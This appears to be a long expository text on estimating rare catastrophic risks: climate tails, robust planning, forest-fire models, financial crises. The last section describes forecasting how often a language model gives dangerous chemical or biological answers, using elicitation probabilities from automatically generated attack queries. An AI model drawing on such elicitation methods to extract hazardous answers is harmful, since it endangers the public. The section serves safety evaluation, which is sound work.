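Economists usually assume that losing a given amount hurts more the poorer people are. They describe how much more with a number η, called relative risk aversion, and often set it at 2. The loss from having consumption c is then 1/c, which doubles each time consumption halves and has no upper limit. If the planner knows s, the expected loss is e^(s²/2), or 1.65 when s is 1.

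Now suppose that the planner has to estimate s from n observations. Weitzman starts with a prior (the probabilities before seeing any data) proportional to s^(−k), a form that does not depend on the unit of measurement. After n observations, the probability of a large s falls roughly as s^(−(n+k)). Averaging the normal curve over all values of s gives a predictive distribution called Student's t:

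f(y) ∝ [1 + y²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2)

Here v is the average of the squared observations. The curve looks almost normal in the middle, but far out it falls only as a power of y. The tail gets lighter with more data but remains a power law for any finite n.

For each value of s, the expected loss is still e^(s²/2), and the planner has to average this over s. This loss grows faster than any power of s falls, so the average is infinite. Weitzman proved a more general version, which he called the dismal theorem. It covers other thin-tailed curves and uses the value of one more unit of future consumption instead of the total loss.

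The first half of the argument has a simpler parallel. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x is e^(−rx), but the rate r is uncertain and has a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, so that its average is a/b. Averaging over r gives

P(X > x) = (b/(b + x))^a

The exponential tail has become a power law with exponent a. The same would happen to van Dantzig's flood line if its slope had a gamma distribution. When a and b are both 4, r averages 1. The chance of exceeding 5 is then 3.9%, compared with 0.7% if r were exactly 1, and the chance of exceeding 20 is 1 in 1,296 instead of 1 in 485 million.

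A heavy tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. In this example, the average of x rises only from 1 to 1.33. Weitzman's result also requires a loss that grows without limit, and fast enough that the falling probabilities don't keep the expected loss finite.

### Where the infinity comes from

The theorem holds for 50 observations as well as for five, but with 50 the infinite expected loss comes from consumption levels too low to be meaningful. Suppose k is 1 and s is estimated at 1 from the observations. With 50 observations, the contributions to the expected loss shrink as consumption falls, and begin to grow again only when ln c falls below −50, where the whole world would be consuming about two-millionths of a cent a year.

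Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the expected loss finite. With five observations, the expected loss is 2.5 if consumption cannot fall below 1% of today's level, 3.3 if the floor is 0.1%, and more than 30 if it is one-millionth. With 50 observations, it is about 1.7 for all three floors, hardly more than if the planner knew s. Weitzman accepts that the expected loss converges for any given floor as data accumulate, but argues that data on climate catastrophe are scarce. His n is an abstract measure of knowledge, so nobody can say whether climate science is closer to five observations or to 50.

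Nordhaus objected to the assumption of unlimited loss. Suppose the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 to the power 1,000,000, but no society behaves this way. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the 2009 paper that prompted Weitzman's reply, Nordhaus concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations.

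Weitzman had in fact put a limit on the loss himself. He based it on a parameter λ, which measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, much as economists put a value on a small reduction in a person's risk of death. With η at 2, the lowest level of consumption is 1/(1 + λ), and the share of consumption worth paying to remove a catastrophe of probability q is

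w = qλ/(1 + qλ)

For a single human life, λ is around 100 years of consumption. At that value, people should pay 33% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Weitzman thought the end of civilization deserved a much higher value. If λ is 1,000, the share rises to 83%, and at 10,000 it is 98%. The answer is no longer infinite, but it depends on the value of λ for civilization, which nobody knows how to measure.

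Millner thinks a better solution to this problem is to replace the usual loss with one that levels off smoothly near zero consumption. In his example with a very heavy tail, the value of a sure unit of future consumption varies by a factor of about 100 million as the parameter that sets the limit goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes above 1. He also cites Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that, when the loss is limited, outcomes of sufficiently small probability do not affect the ranking of two policies. He concludes that a limit solves the problem for policy choice. That conclusion is too strong, because the limit determines which probabilities are small enough to ignore, and in Weitzman's formula a 0.5% chance is far from negligible.

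Surveys may not settle the limit either. Millner shows that society's total loss can be infinite even when each person's loss is limited, if a few people are extremely averse to risk. A catastrophe that brings consumption to zero would also reduce the population, but the usual formulas average only over people who are alive, so they omit the missing people.

### Tests against physics and economic history

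Another line of attack accepts the unlimited loss but denies that the tail is heavy enough. Climate sensitivity describes the eventual warming, and the higher it is, the longer the warming takes. Millner uses a simple model of a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide in which warming after t years is

T(t) = S·[1 − exp(−K√t/S)]

where K is a constant. However large S is, T(t) stays below K√t. At a date when K√t is 5°C, a sensitivity of 3°C has produced 2.4°C of warming and one of 12°C has produced only 4.1°C. Nordhaus proposed a limit on sensitivity itself. From 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, he estimated that it should not exceed about 12°C.

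A limit on temperature does not limit the damage, though. Millner points out that standard economic models keep consumption above zero even at an average temperature that would boil blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at some finite temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite again, provided the loss has no limit and η is at least 1.

He also derives a condition for the damage to matter less. Suppose consumption falls as T^(−γ) at high warming T, and T has a tail exponent of α. With η above 1, the expected loss is finite only if

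α > γ(η − 1)

Nordhaus's model has a γ of 2, and the Roe–Baker tail has an α of 1, so η must be below 1.5. With Weitzman's estimate of about 6.7 for γ, η must be below 1.15. The usual η of 2 exceeds both limits. With the power law from Weitzman's lecture, where α is about 3, an η of 2 is within the limit if γ is 2 but not if γ is 6.7. The result therefore depends on how much damage occurs at temperatures for which economists have no observations.

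Nordhaus looked for evidence in past economic collapses, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a tail exponent of 4.2 for falls of at least about 15% and 2.4 for the most extreme falls. With an exponent of 3, the expected loss would be infinite only if η were 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally estimate. But he admits that the most extreme observations all came from Liberia, and a country in crisis can still get help from trade with the rest of the world, which a global catastrophe would remove.

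Nordhaus also objects that the theorem does not imply any particular policy. If one more unit of future consumption has infinite value, it follows only that people should save something for the future. Millner proves that if people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, it is still best to save less than everything. He doubts that climate policy can guarantee such a transfer, since a catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. If the expected loss is infinite under all of them, comparing expected losses cannot rank them, even when one clearly makes catastrophe less likely.

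Weitzman did not want economists to abandon cost-benefit analysis, and warned against "a Hamlet-like paralysis". He argued that once the infinity is removed, the answer depends on obscure choices about how to cut off the tail. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than it supports the theorem itself. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put heavy-tailed inputs into a climate-economy model and found that estimates of welfare depended strongly on tail risks, although the weight given to future generations could still matter. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss to outcomes the IPCC would call extremely unlikely (a chance of 5% or less).

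A planner can test for this dependence by including rarer and rarer events until the recommended plan stops changing. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) gives the example of a rule on how far to build from an earthquake fault. If the best distance is 100 metres for the 100-year earthquake and hardly changes for the 10,000-year one, the far tail is unimportant. If the distance keeps growing as rarer earthquakes are included, no plan is best. Nordhaus concluded that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

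### Planning with many models

A planner whose answer depends on an unknown tail can turn to robust planning. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted one form of it, robust control, from engineering. The planner starts with a fitted model p and considers every model q within a stated distance of it, then chooses the plan with the lowest expected loss under the worst of these models. Their usual measure of distance is relative entropy,

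D(q, p) = Σ q·ln(q/p)

This distance measures how quickly data from q would reveal that p is wrong. Suppose the fitted model p gives a flood a 1% chance each year, and the planner considers every model within a distance of 0.01. The worst of these gives a yearly chance of about 2.7%. If it were true, 100 years of data would typically favour it over the fitted model by only 2.7 to 1, so the planner has good reason to take it seriously.

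This method handles moderate errors well but has trouble with extreme tails. If losses follow a power law without limit, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for any distance above zero, because moving a tiny probability to an enormous loss barely changes the distance from the fitted model. And if the fitted model gives an event zero probability, as the first fit did for the heat in Kelowna, any model that allows the event is infinitely far away. Robust control therefore needs a limit on losses and a fitted model that gives every possible event some probability.

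Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does not need a fitted model. For each possible state of the world, the planner calculates how much worse each plan does than the best plan for that state. This difference is the regret, and the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for problems with too many uncertainties to set out in a small table. Planners start with a proposed plan and test it in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, without first deciding how likely each one is. A statistical search then finds the conditions the failures share, and the planners revise the plan to deal with them. They ask only at the end how likely those conditions would have to be to justify the extra cost. In a study for a Southern California water agency, the existing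 plan did badly when rainfall declined, climate change reduced imported water and less rain soaked into the ground.

### Choosing a sea wall

Suppose a coastal town has to choose between a low wall, a high wall, and a low wall with foundations wide enough that the town can raise it later. The table gives each option's total cost, including construction and later damage, in millions of dollars for three values of climate sensitivity.

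| Plan | 2.5°C | 3°C | 5°C | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 120 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 650 |
| Expandable wall | 160 | 160 | 400 | 400 | 60 |
| High wall | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 250 |

A certainty-equivalent planner uses the best estimate of 3°C and builds the low wall. A planner who minimizes maximum regret builds the expandable wall, which is never more than $60 million worse than the best choice. A planner who compares the walls only by their highest possible cost builds the high wall.

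If sensitivity is either 3 or 5°C, the expandable wall has a lower expected cost than the low wall when the chance of 5°C is above 6.25%, and a lower expected cost than the high wall when that chance is below 79%. If the town's fitted model puts the chance at 5%, the low wall has an expected cost of $164 million, compared with $172 million for the expandable wall. Under robust control with an allowed distance of 0.01, however, the town would consider chances of up to about 8% and choose the expandable wall. Under robust decision making, analysts would give officials the 6.25% threshold and let them debate whether the real chance is higher.

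The simplest objection to robust rules is that they cost money. At a 5% chance, the expandable wall costs the town $8 million more on average, and if sensitivity turns out to be 3°C, the town will have spent $40 million unnecessarily. That is modest compared with the $600 million loss the wall could avoid, but at 3°C the high wall would cost $230 million more than the low one. A town that applied the highest-cost rule to every danger would soon run out of money.

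The choice also depends on which states the town includes in its table. Suppose it adds a sensitivity of 8°C, where the three plans cost $2,000 million, $1,500 million and $900 million. The largest regret for the expandable wall rises to $600 million, and minimax regret now selects the high wall. The town has not judged whether 8°C is likely, but in practice including it can affect the choice much as assigning it a probability would. The planner should have to defend including it just as they would defend a probability.

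The highest-cost rule is no help in choosing between plans whose worst cases cost the same. If the town adds a catastrophe that costs $10 billion whatever it builds, all three plans have the same highest cost. That catastrophe doesn't affect the choice under minimax regret, because no plan does any better in it. Nordhaus similarly argues that if no policy can prevent the worst asteroid collisions, they should not affect the choice of policy. The choice is harder when each plan carries its own risk of catastrophe. Weitzman asks how to compare the heavy tail of climate change with the heavy tails of possible remedies, such as nuclear power and deliberate intervention in the climate, and admits that he does not know.

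Expandable plans avoid some of these problems, but only if the warning comes in time. Some critics of the dismal theorem, including Nordhaus, argued that the world could adjust its policies if the climate turned out to be very sensitive. Weitzman replied that about 70% of added carbon dioxide remains in the air after 10 years, 35% after a century and 20% after 1,000 years. A town may be able to raise its wall within a few years of a warning, but in 2009 Weitzman knew of no technology that could remove carbon dioxide quickly on a large scale.

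## The forest-fire model, the fund losses of August 2007 and risk created by planning

The planner in the last example had to guess which climate the town would face, but that climate was the same whatever sea wall the town built. In several theories of complex systems, however, the hazard depends on the plan. According to these theories, the worst disasters come from the way people build and run a system, sometimes from the precautions themselves, and a very small shock can set one off.

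### Avalanches in a sandpile

The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published the best-known theory of this kind in 1987, using a sandpile as their model. Grains drop one at a time onto random cells of a grid. A cell that reaches four grains topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbours. If a neighbour then has four grains, it topples too. Grains that cross the edge leave the pile.

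At first, little happens as the pile fills up. Eventually grains fall off the edge as fast as new ones are added, and by then about 45% of the cells are one grain short of toppling. The next grain may cause no toppling, or it may start an avalanche that crosses the whole grid. Avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law, up to a limit set by the size of the grid. Physicists call a system critical when a small disturbance can spread any distance through it. The pile reaches this state without anyone adjusting it, so Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld called the process self-organized criticality.

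A single dropped grain sets off every avalanche, small or large, so a large one doesn't need an extra mechanism as a dragon-king does. The full pile is also a stationary process, so a tail fitted to its smaller avalanches gives about the right frequency for the large ones. But to predict what the next grain will do, you would have to know where it will land and how many grains are in every cell. If real disasters worked like this, fitting a tail would be a good way to estimate how often they happen, but it would give no warning of any particular one.

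Physicists have also applied the idea to forest fires. In the usual model, a tree sprouts in each empty cell with a fixed probability, and an occasional lightning strike burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The forest, which nobody manages or tries to protect, thickens until large fires thin it out.

### A forest with a planner

Carlson and Doyle added a planner to the forest-fire model in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. Each cell in their 32-by-32 grid is empty or holds a tree. One spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, that tree and every tree connected to it burn. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold trees afterwards.

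If the planner plants at random, the yield rises with tree density until trees fill about 59% of the cells. Around that density, separate clusters join into one that spans the grid. At a density of 90%, nearly all the trees belong to one cluster. A spark then has about a 90% chance of burning 90% of the grid, so the average yield is only 0.90 − 0.81, or 9%.

Carlson and Doyle then planted the forest for a particular pattern of sparks. Sparks were common in one corner and became rarer away from it, falling off as quickly as the tail of a normal curve. Starting with an empty grid, their program added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. The yield rose above 90%. The trees formed compact blocks separated by lines of empty cells, which acted as firebreaks, and the blocks were smaller where sparks were more common.

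This forest had far more trees than a random forest at the critical density, yet its fires were much smaller on average. Fire sizes still followed a power law. The sparks had a thin-tailed distribution, so the heavy tail in fire sizes came from the design, which left large blocks of trees undivided where fires were unlikely to start.

The design works badly when its assumptions are wrong. If sparks fall evenly over a forest planned for a concentrated pattern, the probability of a fire rises in proportion to its size, so the largest fires become the most common. Fire can also pass from one block to the next if a tree grows in a firebreak. In a random forest, the pattern of sparks makes no difference to the fires, and one extra tree hardly matters. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) calls the behaviour of such designed systems "robust yet fragile".

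### How planning produces a power law

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, reduced the argument to a problem without a grid. Suppose fires of type i occur with probability p_i and burn an area l_i. The planner gives each type an amount r_i of some resource, such as firebreaks, and more of it makes the fire smaller:

l_i = r_i^(−β)

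The planner has a fixed total R to divide among the types and wants to minimize the expected loss, the sum of p_i·l_i. At the best division, moving a little of the resource from one type to another saves nothing, so the marginal benefit is the same for all of them:

β·p_i·r_i^(−β−1) = λ

where λ is a constant. It follows that r_i is proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)). Substituting this into the formula for l_i and solving for p_i gives

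p_i ∝ l_i^(−(1+1/β))

This is a power law, whatever probabilities the planner started with. If there are enough types to treat the sizes as continuous, the chance of a fire larger than l falls as l^(−1/β), so the tail exponent α is 1/β.

If firebreaks divide a region into square blocks, halving the width of the blocks doubles the length of firebreak and quarters the area of each block. The area of a block is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the resource, firebreak length, which suggests that β is 2 and α is 0.5.

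A small example shows what the planner risks. Suppose a forest has two regions and three units of firebreak, and eight of every nine sparks land in the west. With β at 2, the optimal plan puts two units in the west and one in the east. A fire in the west then burns 0.25 and a fire in the east burns 1, for an average loss of 0.33. An equal split would lose 0.44 wherever the sparks landed. If the pattern reverses and eight of every nine sparks land in the east, that plan loses 0.92, more than twice as much as the equal split.

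A planner who is more confident in the expected pattern of sparks can lose more if that pattern is wrong. If the west is expected to get 1,000 sparks for every one in the east, the best plan gives the west ten times as much firebreak as the east. This plan loses a third as much as an equal split if the pattern holds, but 30 times as much if it reverses. Optimizing this way is called certainty-equivalent planning, because it treats the expected pattern as certain.

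### Comparing the theories with real fires

Doyle and Carlson compared their formula with 4,284 fires on land managed by the US Fish and Wildlife Service between 1986 and 1995. An α of 0.5 fitted well. In the standard self-organized forest-fire model, α is about 0.15, so half of all fires above a given size would be at least 100 times that size, compared with one in ten when α is 0.5.

The theories also disagree about the effect of dimension. Adding a dimension makes the tail lighter in the sandpile and forest-fire models but heavier in Doyle and Carlson's model, because there α is 1/d in d dimensions. Doyle and Carlson pointed out that brush fires in California's rugged terrain fitted a one-dimensional model, with an α of 1. But they seem to have chosen the dimension after seeing the data, which makes the match less impressive than it looks.

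Optimization can also lead to different exponents. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the planned forest and found an α of 1 + 1/d, or 1.5 in two dimensions. Their simulations on a 128-by-128 grid agreed. They noted that α was about 1 in Carlson and Doyle's own simulations and about 0.5 for real fires.

| Source of the exponent | Tail exponent | Share of fires above a given size that are at least 100 times that size |
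|---|---|---|
| Self-organized forest-fire model | 0.15 | 50% |
| Resource model with β = 2 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Carlson and Doyle's planned forest | about 1 | about 1% |
| Newman and colleagues' planned forest | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| Real fires | about 0.5 | about 10% |

Manning, Carlson and Doyle later explained much of the gap in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. In a one-dimensional model with a fixed number of firebreaks, α is about 2 for small fires, where firebreaks are dense, and about 1 for large ones, where they are sparse. The formulas 1 + 1/d and 1/d are therefore both right, but for different parts of the forest. They also conceded that the original model breaks down as the grid grows, because firebreaks are lines of empty cells that take up a smaller and smaller share of the land, so adding them sacrifices almost none of the forest.

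This resolves the contradiction but lets the theory fit a wide range of exponents, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to derive theirs. One of them appears in the derivation above, which assumes that the loss is a power of the resource. Doyle and Carlson admitted that nobody had optimized the forests in their data as a whole, and that fires recorded before people intervened had about the same exponent.

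*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists optimized tolerance as one of several mechanisms that produce such tails. Another, proposed as a model of biological extinction, has nearly the same mathematics but no planner. A straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes therefore cannot show which mechanism produced it. Carlson and Doyle agreed that the power law was the least important feature of their model. They suggested testing a system more directly by rearranging a small part of it, or by replacing a carefully designed part with a random one. If the behaviour changes radically, the system probably depends on its design.

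Even if the theory describes real forests poorly, it shows that a planner can often protect against very large losses by giving up only a little yield. When Newman and colleagues made their forester averse to such losses, the largest fires became far rarer, while the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion. They expected the smaller blocks of trees to also limit the damage from gaps in the firebreaks and from a shift in where sparks land, but did not test this. They warned that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

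### Normal accidents

Safety equipment in a reactor can itself cause trouble, unlike a firebreak, which only stops fires. Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that complexity in engineered and evolved systems mainly serves to make them robust, but can also make them fragile in new ways.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a similar conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at Three Mile Island. He classified systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that its operators do not expect or cannot see. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving no slack for operators to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but has plenty of slack.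 A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are normal, meaning inevitable rather than frequent.

Perrow's reason was partly organizational. A complex system needs decentralized control so that operators can deal with odd failures on the spot, but a tightly coupled system needs central control so that the response is fast and coordinated. He thought no organization could do both well, and he recommended abandoning some systems that needed both, including nuclear power.

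Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organizations seemed to manage it. They studied air traffic control, nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organizations. On a carrier's flight deck, orders normally come from above, but even the most junior sailor can stop operations if they see a danger. Summarizing this research, Cooke lists other shared traits, including deference to expertise and a constant search for small problems before they grow.

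In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had exploded by accident, which favours the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many close calls, and safety measures had contributed to some of them. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near an early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland. Its crew was there to confirm that the base was still standing if communications failed. If the bomber had hit the base, the loss of contact could have looked like a Soviet attack.

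Close calls don't settle the argument, because Perrow's supporters can take them as evidence that an accident is coming and his critics can take them as evidence that the safeguards work. Cooke notes the common complaint that Perrow's theory is vague and hard to test. There is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, and an "inevitable" accident could happen once in 10 years or once in 10,000. The high-reliability view has a similar weakness. Researchers tend to identify these organizations by their good records, but by the rule of three, a short record without a disaster provides little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Both theories are more useful for deciding what to inspect than for estimating risk.

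### Value at risk and 25 standard deviations

Financial markets can be studied more closely, because prices are recorded daily and the people who make the estimates also trade on them. The most widely used estimate is value at risk, which became standard at banks in the 1990s. A portfolio should lose more than its one-day 99% value at risk on only one day in 100. If daily returns follow a normal curve with a mean near zero, the 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations. For a portfolio of $100 million with a daily standard deviation of 1%, it is $2.33 million.

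The 99% value at risk does not show how bad losses can be on the one day in 100 that exceeds it. Student's t curve with a tail exponent of 3, a common rough model for share prices, puts the 99% value at risk at 2.62 standard deviations, only slightly more than the 2.33 for a normal curve with the same standard deviation. The two curves give enormously different probabilities for much larger losses.

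That difference became a public joke in August 2007, when Goldman Sachs announced that one of its largest hedge funds, GEO, had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators reported that such a move should happen once in 100,000 years.

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often large daily losses should occur if returns are normally distributed and a year has 250 trading days. A loss of at least three standard deviations should occur about once in three years, one of at least five about once in 14,000 years, and one of at least seven once in 3.1 billion years. A 25-standard-deviation loss should occur about once in 1.3 × 10^135 years, so the 100,000-year figure was too low by 130 orders of magnitude.

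Dowd and colleagues expected the objection that real losses have heavy tails. They replied that this made no practical difference, since even a probability 100 orders of magnitude higher would be negligible. Their reply is wrong for the tails found in markets. Under the t curve above, a loss of 25 standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 74,000 each day, or once in roughly 300 years, so one such day would be unlucky but believable.

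An extreme loss is therefore strong evidence against the normal curve. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this point about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners blamed its 1998 collapse on a "10 sigma" event. The chance of such a loss on a given day is about 1 in 10^23 under a normal curve and 1 in 4,800 under the t curve. Even someone who had given the t curve a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right should prefer it by nearly 3 billion to 1 after the loss.

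But a heavy tail cannot explain Viniar's "several days in a row". If the days were independent, the t curve would give two such losses on consecutive days only about once in 22 million years, so whatever happened on the first day must have made another loss on the second more likely.

### Crowded strategies in August 2007

Many of the funds that lost money that week used computers to trade shares according to statistical patterns. They bought some shares and sold others short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Because the shares they bought and the shares they sold short were about equal in value, a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on the funds. The S&P 500 ended the week slightly higher.

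Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did not have the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, betting that both would reverse. They assumed that a fund bought $4 of shares and sold $4 short for every dollar of its own money.

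Between Tuesday 7 August and Thursday 9 August, the simulated strategy lost about 25% of its capital, which Lo and Mueller describe as a seven-standard-deviation event. On Friday it gained about 24%. Heavy selling by funds with similar portfolios could cause such a fall and rebound, because prices recover once the selling stops. News about the companies would be unlikely to push thousands of share prices one way for three days and then back again.

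Khandani and Lo therefore proposed that one or more large funds had sold their portfolios quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. This pushed down the prices of shares those funds owned and pushed up the prices of shares they had sold short. Other funds held many of the same positions, so they lost money too. They had to cut back, which moved prices further, and any fund that sold out on Thursday missed Friday's recovery.

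The simulation also suggests why so many funds were exposed. Before borrowing and trading costs, the strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably in part because more money was invested in trading the same patterns. Funds could keep their returns up only by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo called their account a hypothesis because they had inferred the sales from prices, but the Friday reversal is hard to explain otherwise.

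A longer record would not have warned these funds because, as Lo and Mueller point out, markets are non-stationary. Khandani and Lo tested the strategy on data from August and September 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was failing, and found no comparable losses. The danger in 2007 came from the number of funds using the strategy, which had changed since 1998.

### Endogenous risk

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin had described this mechanism a few years earlier. They called it endogenous risk, meaning risk that arises from how people respond to their own estimates and safeguards. Their example was the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway sideways when crowds walked over it on its opening day in June 2000. If 1,000 people choose their steps independently, the chance that they all walk in time is practically zero. But people on a swaying bridge adjust their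 steps to keep their balance, which makes it sway more, so a small wobble can make marching in step almost certain. (Later research suggests that the swaying can start before people fall into step, but it still comes from how they keep their balance.)

Value at risk can have the same effect in a market. Suppose a fund limits its one-day value at risk to $10 million. If the daily standard deviation is 1%, it can hold $429 million of shares. If a calm period lowers the standard deviation to 0.5%, the measured risk halves and the fund can double its holding to $858 million. If the standard deviation then returns to 1%, the fund has to sell half its shares, and so does every other fund with the same rule.

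Borrowing adds a second feedback. Suppose a group of funds owns $8 of shares for each dollar of capital and wants to keep that ratio. If prices fall by 1%, a fund with $100 million of capital loses $8 million. To get back to eight times its remaining $92 million, it must sell $56 million of shares, about 7% of what it holds. If the price drops by 1% whenever the funds together sell 10% of their holdings, these sales lower it by another 0.7%, which leads to more sales. When each 1% fall leads to a further fall of f%, the total fall is

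1%/(1 − f)

which has the same form as the formula for climate sensitivity. With f at 0.7, the price falls by 3.3% and the funds lose about 27% of their capital, though the original shock would have cost them only 8%. If half as much money had followed the strategy, f would have been about 0.35 and the price would have fallen by 1.5%. If f reaches 1, the selling stops only when other buyers step in.

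Each fund in this example could have estimated its risk correctly from a record made when the strategy was less popular. The error arises because the other funds relied on similar records. In Carlson and Doyle's forest, a single planner arranges everything, so the plan fails only if the fire pattern shifts. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces that planner with many self-interested planners who decide independently, which is closer to a market. In that model, the planners' own decisions can shift the pattern.

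Some crises come from outside the system, and feedback needs an initial shock to amplify. The first sales in August 2007 probably had a cause in the mortgage market, outside these strategies. People can easily find a feedback after any crash, so the idea is most useful when someone can measure the feedback beforehand, for instance by counting the funds that own the same shares and adding up how much they have borrowed.

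### Finding the weak points

Planners can use these models to find where a system is fragile. In the forest, the weak points are the large blocks in places where sparks seem rare. In a plant, they are the links through which one failure can quickly reach several backups. In a market, they are positions that many indebted owners would have to sell at the same time. Planners can look for all of these before a disaster happens, without knowing what would trigger it.

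These models do not supply a date or a probability. The sandpile comes closest, because its avalanches have a stable frequency, but no recognizable sign precedes the next large one. In the market example, the estimated loss is very sensitive to f. If the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, a 1% shock could grow to between 2.5% and 5%, and the funds would lose between 20% and 40% of their capital. The probability of the shock itself would still have to come from another source.

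A planner can often reduce a weakness without knowing those numbers, but sometimes only if others act too. If all the funds halved their assets to $4 for each dollar of capital, f would drop to about 0.15 and the same shock would cost them around 5% of their capital instead of 27%. A fund that did this alone would give up half its profit in ordinary years and still lose about 13% in the shock, because the other funds would keep selling. Only a regulator could lower f for everyone, but in 2007 most American hedge funds did not have to report their borrowing to one. Large funds began reporting it in 2012.

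## Forecasting rare outputs of language models from small tests

The developers of a language model can repeat a test as often as their budget allows, whereas nobody can rerun a war or a market crash to see how often it would have ended worse. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The same query can therefore get a refusal on one attempt and a dangerous answer on the next.

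Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. Suppose a developer tries 3,000 queries and gets no dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of a dangerous answer is below 1 in 1,000 per query. A model handling a billion queries a day could therefore still give up to a million dangerous answers a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need three billion test queries without a dangerous answer, all from the same mix of queries that users will send.

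### Measuring how close a query came

A test that records only success or failure misses much of what the developers could learn. Two queries may both get a refusal when tried once, although one would produce a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. Like the height of a tide that stayed below the dike, this probability helps measure the risk of failure even when no failure has occurred.

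Counting failures takes too long when they are very rare. But a language model calculates a probability for each token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of that sentence. For each of ten chemical and nine biological hazards, Jones and colleagues chose a sentence that reveals one piece of harmful information. They had another model write 100,000 queries per hazard to draw that information out, then calculated the probability that the tested model would reply to each query with the chosen sentence.

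They then converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The inner part, −log p, is zero when the behaviour is certain and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The outer part, a second negative logarithm, reverses the order so that more dangerous queries score higher, and spreads the scores over the whole number line. With natural logarithms, a p of one in a million gives a score of −2.6 and a p of one half gives 0.4.

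Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the ξ = 0 case of extreme value theory, the Gumbel distribution. The share S of queries that score above ψ then falls exponentially:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. This is the line that Wemelsfelder drew through the tides, with scores in place of heights. Jones and colleagues fit it by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. One query in n scores above the level where S equals 1/n, so this level is

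ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a

Converting the score back into a probability p_n gives

−log p_n ∝ n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, every tenfold rise in the number of queries multiplies −log p_n by the same fraction.

For example, suppose the top query in 100 has a p of 1 in 1,000,000, and the top query in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has dropped from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold rise in the number of queries.

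| Query | −log10 p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.000001 | Test |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | Test |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 | Forecast |

No query in this test would have produced the behaviour more than about once in 10,000 attempts, but the forecast for 100,000 queries is that one of them will produce it about once in 60 attempts.

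Ten observations are few for such a forecast, because even a good estimate of an exponential tail's slope then has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example, varying the slope by up to one standard error either way gives forecasts for 100,000 queries from 0.007 to 0.06.

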